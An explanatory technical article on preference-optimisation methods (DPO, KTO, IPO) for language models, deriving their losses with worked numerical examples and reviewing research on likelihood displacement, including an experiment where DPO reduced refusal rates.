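# Direct Preference Optimisation and the mismatched-pair reference point in KTO

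## What are DPO and KTO trying to optimise?

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO) both adjust a language model so that its answers fit human judgements of quality. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO, which trains on two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one an annotator preferred. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) introduced the second method, which needs only one response at a time, labelled desirable or undesirable.

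KTO has no second response to compare against, so it needs another standard. In practice, it estimates one by pairing prompts with responses that people or models wrote for other prompts. DPO doesn't need these mismatched pairs because it always compares two responses to the same prompt.

DPO and KTO both grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train one model to predict human preferences and then train the language model to produce responses that the first model scores highly. DPO aims at the same optimum as RLHF without training a separate preference model, and KTO defines reward using the same mathematics.

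### A language model as a policy

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, call this next-token distribution a policy, the term in reinforcement learning for a rule that selects actions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applies the word to the distribution over whole responses, which is the sense that DPO and KTO need. The two usages agree, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

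log π_θ(y|x) = log π_θ(y_1|x) + log π_θ(y_2|x, y_1) + … + log π_θ(y_T|x, y_1, …, y_(T−1))

Here x is the prompt, y is a response of T tokens, and θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09 and a log-probability of −2.41 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

Training on a large body of ordinary text produces a policy that continues text rather than answering questions. In Lambert's example, a model given a question about the capital of France continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. To correct this with supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and raise the log-probability of each answer, usually leaving the prompt's tokens out of the loss. But these data contain only answers to copy, and don't mark any answer as bad or one acceptable answer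 as better than another. Xiao and Zhu also point out that preferences about tone and style are hard to express as a set of example answers.

A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model usually becomes the reference model, π_ref. Later training changes the policy, and the log-ratio measures how much it has changed on a given response:

log-ratio = log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

If the reference model gives the three-token response a probability of 0.03 and the policy gives it 0.09, the log-ratio is log 3, or about 1.1 nats. A negative log-ratio means the response is less likely under the policy than under the reference model. If training starts from the reference model, every log-ratio is initially zero.

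### From comparisons to a reward

In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the fine-tuned model generates two responses to a prompt x and a person chooses between them. Each choice gives a record (x, y_w, y_l), where y_w is the winning response and y_l the losing one. Lambert attributes part of the method's appeal to people finding it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. He also warns that the winner need not be correct, because both answers may be wrong and y_w may only be less wrong.

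To get from choices to numbers, RLHF usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a reward r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, so a reward gap of 0 gives a preference probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Under this model, people pick the lower-reward response about one time in eight when the gap is 2.

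Rewards on this scale have no natural zero. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. This is convenient for DPO, but it is a problem for a method that learns from single responses, because such a method needs some reward level above which a response counts as good.

The Bradley-Terry model makes a strong assumption about people's preferences. It gives each response a single reward, so if people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they must also tend to prefer A to C. Lambert notes that measured preferences may break this rule, and that annotators' preferences can shift as they label many examples in a row. He still calls the model a useful approximation, which seems fair as long as we remember that the later derivation of DPO relies on the same assumption.

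Developers then fit a reward model, r_φ, to the records. It is typically a language model with an extra linear layer that outputs one number. Its loss is the negative log-probability of the choices that people made:

L(φ) = −E[log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l))]

Here, E denotes an average over the dataset. The loss on a record is 0.13 if the reward model scores y_w 2 points higher than y_l, and 2.13 if it scores y_l 2 points higher. The reward model is trained on pairs, but once trained it scores each response on its own, as Xiao and Zhu stress. According to Rafailov and colleagues, earlier RLHF work also shifted the scores so that they averaged zero for each prompt. This convention sets the constant that comparisons do not determine.

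### Reward minus a penalty for drift

The policy is then trained to produce responses with high reward, but this training needs some restraint. The reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data, and a policy trained only to maximise reward can move far away from such text. According to Lambert, the policy can then repeat text, switch languages suddenly, or produce mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow to an extremely wrong answer. Rafailov and colleagues add that it can lose variety, collapsing onto single high-reward answers.

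RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from the reference model. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected log-ratio over responses from the policy:

KL(π_θ || π_ref) = E[log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], with y drawn from π_θ

Suppose only two responses are possible. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92. The KL divergence is their average weighted by the policy's probabilities, which is 0.19 nats. It is never negative, even though individual log-ratios can be, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

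In practice, there are too many possible responses to enumerate, so implementations sample some and average their log-ratios. An average over a few samples can be negative, even though the true divergence cannot. The samples also have to come from the policy, because an average over responses from another source estimates a different quantity. Both points matter for KTO, which needs an estimate of the same divergence that takes little compute.

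The objective of RLHF puts the two parts together:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ || π_ref), with x drawn from the dataset and y from π_θ

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the first response in the toy example has a reward of 1, the second has a reward of 0, and β is 1. The reference model scores 0.5, since its divergence from itself is zero. The policy with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 scores 0.8 − 0.19 = 0.61. A policy that always produces the first response gets the full reward, but its penalty is 0.69, so it scores 0.31, which is lower than the reference model's score. The score is highest when the probability of the first response is about 0.73. If β is lowered to 0.1, the always-first policy scores higher than the 0.8 policy, at 0.93 compared with 0.78.

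Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still restrain the optimisation with a KL penalty against a reference policy.

Ordinary gradient descent cannot optimise this objective directly. The expectation is over responses sampled from the policy, and each response is a sequence of discrete tokens. A small change in a parameter shifts the token probabilities smoothly, but a sampled token either stays the same or changes to another one, so gradients of the reward cannot be backpropagated through the sampled text. Policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, instead sample responses, score them, and change the log-probability of each response in proportion to its score. In Xiao and Zhu's derivation, the reward appears only as a multiplier, so it need not be differentiable.

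The standard implementation includes the penalty in each response's score, which is r_φ(x, y) minus β times the response's log-ratio. It maximises that score with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change at each update. Throughout training, the policy must generate new text and the reward model must score it. Ethayarajh and colleagues call RLHF slow, largely because of this sampling, and often unstable.

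DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, under the Bradley-Terry model, a developer can aim for the optimum of the same objective by training on the preference records with a classification loss. This loss uses the two responses' log-ratios in place of their rewards.

### Two answers, or one

Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue. Answer A explains that air scatters blue light more strongly than red. Answer B claims that the sky reflects the sea. An annotator sees both answers and ranks A above B, which produces one preference record. A user of a chat product sees only A and clicks the thumbs-up button, which produces a record containing the prompt, the response and the label "desirable".

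The two records carry different information. We can't tell from the ranking whether A is any good, since a mediocre answer would also have beaten B, or from the thumbs-up whether another answer would have been better.

Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO because, they argue, labels on single responses are more abundant than preferences, and cheaper and faster to collect. Lambert gives some support for the claim about abundance. He lists a positive or negative mark on a single response among the most common ways to collect feedback on models already in use. He also reports that training on rankings remains the common practice.

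Preferences are easy to turn into single labels: mark y_w desirable and y_l undesirable, and n preferences become 2n examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this in their experiments, though they call the assumption behind it naive. When two responses are close in quality, the rejected one may still be a good answer. The reverse conversion needs two responses to the same prompt with opposite labels, which feedback from a chat product often lacks.

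DPO fits the probabilities of human choices, and its ideal solution is the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, whereas KTO maximises a model of human utility. Ethayarajh and colleagues started from prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO keeps the log-ratio as its measure of reward, and its loss falls as the rewards of desirable responses rise above a reference point and those of undesirable responses drop below it. The coefficient β also appears in KTO, where it sets how quickly utility levels off, though Ethayarajh and colleagues say its effect in practice is similar to its effect in DPO.

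The terms "reference model" and "reference point" are easy to confuse. The reference model is a frozen neural network that both DPO and KTO normally use to compute log-ratios. The reference point, z0, is a number that KTO subtracts from a log-ratio. If z0 is 0.4 nats, a response with a log-ratio of 1.1 counts as a gain of 0.7. A response with a log-ratio of 0.2 counts as a loss, even though the policy gives it a higher probability than the reference model does. DPO has no separate z0 and instead subtracts the log-ratio of the rejected response, y_l, from that of the preferred response, y_w.

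KTO defines z0 as the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. Measuring it by sampling responses from the policy would bring back the step that made RLHF slow, so KTO estimates it from responses already in the training data, each paired with a prompt it does not answer. "Pair" therefore has two meanings in this literature. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, while a matched or mismatched pair is one prompt with one response. Only KTO's estimate of z0 uses mismatched pairs.

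## How does the KL-regularised objective become a classification loss?

The policy that maximises the RLHF objective has an exact formula, but evaluating it directly would take a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this formula to express the reward in terms of the policy. When they substituted that reward into the Bradley-Terry model, the sum cancelled, leaving a loss that a developer can compute from four log-probabilities.

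### The best policy

For a single prompt x, the aim is to find the probabilities π(y|x) that maximise

Σ_y π(y|x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Here Σ_y means a sum over all possible responses. Because β is positive, dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum without changing which policy attains it:

minimise Σ_y π(y|x) [log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β]

The reward term equals log exp(r(x, y)/β), so we can move it inside the logarithm:

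minimise Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

This is almost a KL divergence. The trouble is that the terms π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) are positive but don't generally sum to 1, so they aren't probabilities. Dividing each by their total fixes that. The total is the partition function, Z(x), and the division produces a proper distribution, π*:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

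π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Substituting Z(x) π*(y|x) into the denominator gives

Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / (Z(x) π*(y|x))] = KL(π || π*) − log Z(x)

The term log Z(x) comes out of the sum because it is the same for every response and the probabilities π(y|x) sum to 1. It depends on the prompt, the reward, the reference model and β, but not on π, so changing π can lower the total only by lowering the KL divergence. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

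Multiplying by −β again shows that any policy π scores β log Z(x) − β KL(π || π*) on the original objective. In the earlier two-response example with β = 1, Z is 1.86, so the best possible score is log 1.86, or 0.62.

The best policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds against another response by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

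Rafailov and colleagues credit the formula to earlier work on reinforcement learning. On its own it isn't much use for training a language model, because computing Z(x) requires a probability and a reward for every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible responses of 20 tokens.

### Solving for the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* gives

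log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term, β times the log-ratio, is the implicit reward. The second is a constant for each prompt and is impractical to compute. The reward of a response is therefore its implicit reward under the optimal policy plus this constant.

To use this in the Bradley-Terry model, we need the difference between the rewards of y_w and y_l:

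r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log(π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) + β log Z(x) − β log(π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) − β log Z(x)

Both responses answer the same prompt, so both carry the same β log Z(x), and the two copies cancel. With responses to different prompts the constants would generally differ and stay in the equation, which is why a method that trains on single responses needs something else in their place. For a pair, the probability of the human choice becomes

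P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(β log(π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

Z(x) also cancels when there are more than two responses. Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of the DPO loss for full rankings under the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining response. Every choice is among responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) drops out each time.

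Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the formula for the reward gap follows from the KL-regularised objective alone and does not depend on Bradley-Terry. They put the same gap into two older models of comparison that give some probability to a tie, and obtained two variants of DPO that can learn from pairs of responses of equal quality.

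### The loss

The last equation contains the unknown policy π*. DPO puts the trainable policy π_θ in its place and adjusts θ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

L_DPO(θ) = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))]

This is the loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward substituted for r_φ. It is also logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no label. The label records which response won, and the only input is the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. For each record, the developer needs the log-probability of each response under both the policy and the reference model.

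Suppose the preferred response has a log-ratio of 1.1 and the rejected one has −0.4. With β = 1, the scaled difference is 1.5 and the loss is 0.20. With β = 0.1, the scaled difference is 0.15 and the loss is 0.62, slightly below the 0.69 that every record has when the policy equals the reference model.

It remains to show that minimising this loss leads back to π*. Consider one pair in which people prefer the first response with probability p, and write d for the difference between the implicit rewards. The expected loss is

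−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))

Its derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so the minimum is where σ(d) = p, or d = log(p / (1 − p)). This is the log-odds of the preference, which equals the true reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model. A policy that attains the minimum on every pair therefore has the right reward gap between any two responses. Only π* has these gaps, because they fix the ratios between all the probabilities, which must sum to 1.

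### Three responses, worked through

Let a prompt have three possible responses, with β = 1 and these reference probabilities and rewards:

| Response | π_ref | Reward r | π_ref × exp(r) | π* | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 2.793, and dividing each entry by Z gives π*. The last column is log(π*/π_ref), which equals the implicit reward because β is 1. Each implicit reward is the true reward minus log Z, where log Z = 1.027.

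The implicit rewards have different values from the true ones, but the gaps between A, B and C are the same in both sets. B's reward is 1 higher than A's and C's is 1 higher than B's, so C's is 2 higher than A's. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts that people choose C over A 88% of the time, whichever set of rewards we use.

The expected reward under π* is 1.350 and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.323, so the score is 1.027, which equals β log Z as expected. The reference model scores 0.7.

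Response B's probability falls slightly, from 0.300 to 0.292, even though its reward of 1 is above the reference model's average reward of 0.7. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z, which is 1.027 here.

Adding 3 to every reward makes them 3, 4 and 5. This multiplies every entry in the fourth column by exp(3), about 20.1. Their sum, Z, grows by the same factor to 56.1, and log Z becomes 4.027. Dividing by the new Z gives the same π* as before. The log-ratios, the predicted preferences and the DPO loss don't change either.

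### Which reward does DPO learn?

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent, and put them in the same class, if they differ only by some f(x), which can depend on the prompt x but not on the response. For three responses to one prompt, the rewards (0, 1, 2), (3, 4, 5) and (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973) all belong to one class.

Direct Preference Optimisation proves in two lemmas that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy. The policy is the same because exp(f(x)/β) multiplies both the numerator of π* and Z(x), so it cancels. We therefore don't need to know which member of a class is the true reward to find the best policy.

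Theorem 1 of the DPO paper shows that every equivalence class of rewards contains one of the form β log(π/π_ref), so DPO can write rewards this way without loss of generality. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward r in a class gives β log(π*/π_ref), by the earlier rearrangement. The result stays in the same class because β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt.

Each class also contains only one such reward. Suppose two policies π and π′ had implicit rewards that differed by f(x). Then π′(y|x) would equal π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β) for every response. Summing both sides over all responses gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β), so f(x) must be zero.

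The same fact explains why the chosen member has a partition function of 1. When the implicit reward is substituted into the definition of Z(x), the exponential and the logarithm undo each other and π_ref cancels. This leaves the sum of π(y|x) over all responses, which is 1 for any policy. In the example, the three terms are 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. DPO doesn't have to enforce this normalisation because a language model's output probabilities sum to 1 by construction.

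Rafailov and colleagues observe that leaving out the constant β log Z(x) in reinforcement learning doesn't move the optimum, but can make policy-gradient estimates noisy. DPO needs no baseline to correct for this, but some earlier RLHF work subtracted the reward of a human-written answer, which they describe as a rough estimate of the constant from a single sample.

### What the equivalence needs

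The argument that DPO and RLHF share an optimum assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reference model gives every response some probability, the policy can represent π*, and the comparisons cover the responses. Real training can violate any of these assumptions, and the consequences differ for each.

Like the circular preferences mentioned earlier, preferences with a consistent order can violate the Bradley-Terry model. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) test for violations using triangles of responses. Under the model, the log-odds of the first response against the second, the second against the third, and the third against the first must add up to zero. If people prefer C to B 73% of the time and B to A 73% of the time, they must prefer C to A 88% of the time. If they do so only 80% of the time, the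 log-odds add up to about 0.6, and no assignment of rewards reproduces all three figures. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network can't remove this error, because differences between scores always sum to zero around a triangle.

RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward model also has this problem. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy even when preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model, as long as some finite reward function minimises the Bradley-Terry loss.

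The reference model needs full support, so π_ref(y|x) must be above zero for every response. If it is zero for some response, the log-ratio is undefined there and π* also gives that response zero probability, however good it is. A language model with a softmax output meets this condition in theory, but it can still give a good response a tiny probability.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this weakness. Suppose the rejected response is ten times as likely as the preferred one under the reference model, the reward gap is 2 and β is 1. The optimal policy multiplies the preferred response's odds by exp(2), about 7.4, which raises them to only 0.74 to 1, so it still produces the rejected response more often. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives in such cases, but I think this goes too far. The derivation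 does not require π* to favour the preferred response, and with unlimited Bradley-Terry data DPO reaches the same odds. The example is better evidence that a bad reference model can spoil the optimum that both methods share.

The methods differ when the policy has too little flexibility. The formula for π* comes from minimising over all possible distributions, but a network with finitely many parameters can represent only some of them. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest reward the policy can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

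Their counterexample has three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so each response starts with a probability of one third. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. The first is usually preferred, so DPO raises θ, which also lowers the probability of the second response, the best one. If β is 10 and the other comparisons have a negligible effect, θ ends up near 0.1. The best response's probability falls to 0.30, and the expected reward falls from 1 to 0.97. Maximising the RLHF objective with the true rewards and the same one-parameter policy would move θ to about −0.05 and raise the expected reward.

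This shows that DPO can make a policy worse even with unlimited, noise-free data. It is harder to say how often this happens in language models. One parameter for three responses is a severe restriction, and Gopalan and colleagues assume a large β, which keeps the policy near the reference model, whereas Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default. However, Gopalan and colleagues report that on real language models, AuxDPO, their variant with extra variables to compensate for the mismatch, agreed with held-out human preferences more often than DPO.

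Gaps in the data leave the optimum undetermined even when the policy is flexible. In the three-response example, suppose annotators compare only A and C. The loss then depends only on the ratio of C's probability to A's, which should be 2.96. The optimal policy (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) has this ratio, but so does (0.010, 0.960, 0.030), which nearly always produces B, so DPO assigns both the same loss. The RLHF objective would score them differently because its KL penalty covers every response the policy might produce.

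Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO optimised the original objective well in a test where they could measure it. They trained GPT-2-large, a small early language model, to continue film reviews with positive sentiment, and used an existing sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that had direct access to the true reward. DPO and PPO have the same objective, so the result compares how well each optimised it on a small task with clean, artificial preferences.

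### When one response always wins

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues raise a different objection, about preferences that are certain or nearly certain. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between two responses is the log-odds that people prefer one to the other. The gap is 2.2 when they prefer one response 90% of the time, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. If they always prefer it, the gap must be infinite, and π* gives the losing response zero probability. An infinite gap divided by β is still infinite, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy, however large β is.

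Chen and colleagues show that the ideal policy's odds of y_w against y_l equal the reference odds multiplied by (p / (1 − p))^(1/β), where p is the probability that y_w is preferred to y_l. The policy's odds therefore match the reference odds when p = 1/2 and become infinite when p = 1.

People may rarely all agree on which of two answers is better, but a dataset can easily make it look as if they do. If annotators would choose one response 80% of the time and the dataset records a single choice, the observed preference is either 100% or 0%. Even with three independent choices, all three favour the same response about half the time. If a pair has only one recorded winner, no finite reward gap minimises its loss, so further training can always lower the loss by widening the gap.

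RLHF starts from the same data, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it may suffer less because developers regularise the reward model, which in practice doesn't fit these infinite gaps. Since its rewards stay moderate, the KL penalty can still hold the policy near the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that stopping training early can also help, but then the drift depends on the stopping point as well as on β.

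Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) replaces the Bradley-Terry reward in the objective with a response's win rate, which is the probability that people prefer it to a response drawn from μ, the distribution that generated the data. IPO keeps the KL penalty, and its coefficient, written τ in the IPO paper, plays the role of β. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so it stays finite even when everyone prefers the same response. By the same derivation as before, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(win rate / β).

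Turning this into a loss on preference records takes a few more steps. Write h for the log-ratio of y_w minus that of y_l, without β. At the optimum, h equals the difference between their win rates divided by β. The win rates are unknown, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that, averaged over pairs drawn independently from μ, a squared-error loss can use individual choices instead: 1/β for a win and 0 for a loss. Each record counts once in each order, so it contributes (h − 1/β)² + h². Completing the square gives 2(h − 1/(2β))² plus a constant, and the loss becomes

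L_IPO(θ) = E[(h − 1/(2β))²]

apart from a constant factor. IPO is therefore a regression towards a fixed gap, which is 0.5 nats when β is 1 and 5 nats when β is 0.1. If the gap grows beyond the target, the loss rises again, whereas DPO's loss on a recorded winner keeps falling.

If the reference model is uniform over two responses and the first always beats the second, their win rates against the reference model are 3/4 and 1/4, because a response compared with itself counts as half a win. The optimal probability of the first response under IPO is then σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.62 when β is 1 and 0.99 when β is 0.1. Under DPO it is 1 for both values of β.

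Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained policies with the DPO and IPO losses on three abstract actions, using one recorded comparison for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put all the probability on the top action at every strength of regularisation they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when regularisation was strong. This confirms the mathematics, but they left experiments with language models to future work.

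IPO changes DPO's optimum as well as its loss, even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. For A, B and C above, with μ equal to the reference model and β = 1, the win rates are 0.35, 0.57 and 0.76, and the optimal policy is (0.427, 0.317, 0.256), compared with (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) for DPO. Win rates span a much narrower range than the rewards did, so the same β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. A developer who switches losses should therefore retune β.

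How much regularisation IPO restores is also disputed. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits the quadratic loss with keeping the ratio between two responses' probabilities close to its value under the reference model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that controlling this ratio does not control the probabilities, so the KL penalty can fail under IPO too. These claims are compatible because IPO's loss, like DPO's, depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. IPO limits how far apart training can push the responses, but both can become less likely together without changing the loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique optimum only if the data can include every response that the reference model can produce, and they give an example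 with infinitely many solutions when it can't.

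## What does the DPO loss do during training?

Each DPO update pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, with a stronger push on pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-ratios, so it can fall even while the preferred response becomes less likely. Several teams have measured this drop in likelihood, and in one experiment it undid the behaviour that the training was meant to strengthen.

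### Three parts of the gradient

As before, let h be the log-ratio of y_w minus that of y_l. The loss on one record is −log σ(βh), and its derivative with respect to h is −βσ(−βh). Only the policy's log-probabilities change during training, so the chain rule gives

∇L = −β σ(−βh) [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)]

where ∇ collects the derivatives with respect to all the parameters in θ. Gradient descent steps in the opposite direction. The first term in the brackets therefore acts to raise the log-probability of y_w, and the second acts to lower that of y_l.

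The factor σ(−βh) is the weight of the pair. It equals the probability, according to the current implicit rewards, that an annotator would choose the rejected response. If training starts from the reference model, h is initially zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. With β = 0.1, a pair that the implicit reward ranks wrongly by 20 nats has a weight of 0.88, and one that it ranks correctly by the same margin has a weight of 0.12. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight can cause the model to degenerate. A likely reason is that log π_θ(y_l|x) has no lower limit, so without the weight, training keeps pushing it down just as strongly however low it gets.

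The coefficient β multiplies the whole gradient and also sets how wide the gap must be before the weight becomes small. The weight drops to 0.1 at a gap of 22 nats when β is 0.1, but only at 220 nats when β is 0.01. A small β therefore lets the policy move much further from the reference model, as it does in the KL penalty.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) analyses a single gradient step and shows that DPO raises a response's likelihood when its true chance of winning exceeds the chance implied by the current policy. Even a response that wins 60% of its comparisons therefore becomes less likely if the implicit rewards already predict 80%.

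### A low loss with a less likely answer

Suppose β is 0.1 and, after some training, the preferred response has a log-ratio of −5 and the rejected one has −30. The gap is 25 nats and the scaled margin, βh, is 2.5. The loss is 0.079, far below its starting value of 0.69, and the weight is 0.076, so this pair now has little influence on training. Yet the preferred response is about 150 times less likely than it was under the reference model.

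DPO's loss and weight would be the same if the log-ratios were 12.5 for the preferred response and −12.5 for the dispreferred one, even though the preferred response would then be about 270,000 times more likely than before.

If a response is 200 tokens long, a fall of 5 nats in its log-probability averages 0.025 nats per token, so each token's probability drops by only about 2.5% on average. Any particular 200-token answer was also very unlikely to begin with. Which responses gained the lost probability matters more than the size of the fall.

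*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the loss can approach zero whatever happens to the preferred response, as long as the probability of the rejected one goes to zero. Because the loss depends on log probabilities, it is also easier to reduce this way when the rejected response is already the less likely of the two. For example, if the preferred response has a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one has 0.001, lowering the rejected response's probability by 0.0005 widens the gap between their log probabilities by 0.69 nats, while raising the preferred response's probability by the same amount widens it by only 0.005 nats.

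Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for DPO in the open-source training library TRL, also says that DPO typically widens the margin by suppressing rejected responses. For the pair above, the library would log a reward margin of 2.5 and a correct ranking during training, both of which look healthy. The fall in the preferred response's probability would show up only in its log-probability and its implicit reward, which is −0.5.

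### Why the preferred response falls

The gradient contains a term that raises log π_θ(y_w|x), so it may seem odd that this quantity can go down. The reason is that both responses depend on the same parameters. Write g_w and g_l for the two gradients in the brackets. A small step of size η changes the log-probability of the preferred response by approximately

ηβσ(−βh) × (g_w · g_w − g_w · g_l)

and widens the gap h by the same factor times the squared length of g_w − g_l, which is never negative. The preferred response loses probability whenever g_w · g_l is larger than g_w · g_w. For example, with two parameters, let g_w be (1, 0) and g_l be (2, 1). In units of the common factor, the preferred response's log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected one's by −3, so the gap still widens by 2.

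The preferred response's probability can fall during training because a neural network shares parameters between responses. If the policy had a separate adjustable score for every response, training on a single pair would always raise that probability.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement. It occurs when the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even though training reduces the loss. They derived a score, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES), that predicts which pairs cause it. To compute the score, they sum each response's hidden embeddings, the internal vectors from which the network predicts each token. CHES is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. It has the same form as the condition above and is high when the network represents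 the two responses similarly.

The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, which is a considerable simplification. Razin and colleagues therefore tested the CHES score on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by training separately on subsets of 512 pairs at five CHES levels. The probability of the preferred responses fell more at higher CHES levels and rose at the lowest level. Edit distance, an earlier proposal that counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the falls.

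*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, by Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), gives an explanation based on the optimum instead of individual updates. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Suppose that, for some prompt, a response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as every response in the dataset. The best policy under the weaker objective then gives each of the prompt's dataset responses at most 37% of its reference probability. DPO training need not reach such a policy, but the loss does not rule it out.

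### Where the lost probability goes

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They found both kinds when they used DPO to train a model on a single prompt, where it had to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. The preferred token lost at least 0.21 in probability in every run. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. The experiment had no long responses or contradictory records, so these can't explain the result.

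Their analysis suggests why training can make a token with the opposite meaning more likely. The update raises the probability of tokens whose output vectors point along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Whatever the two words have in common, including their negative meaning, largely cancels in that difference, so what remains may point towards unrelated tokens or even opposite ones.

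The second experiment is closer to ordinary safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models that already refused many harmful requests refuse more of them. Each model generated two responses per request, and a judge model marked refusals as preferable. In more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so a reward model chose the preferred one. DPO moved probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on test prompts.

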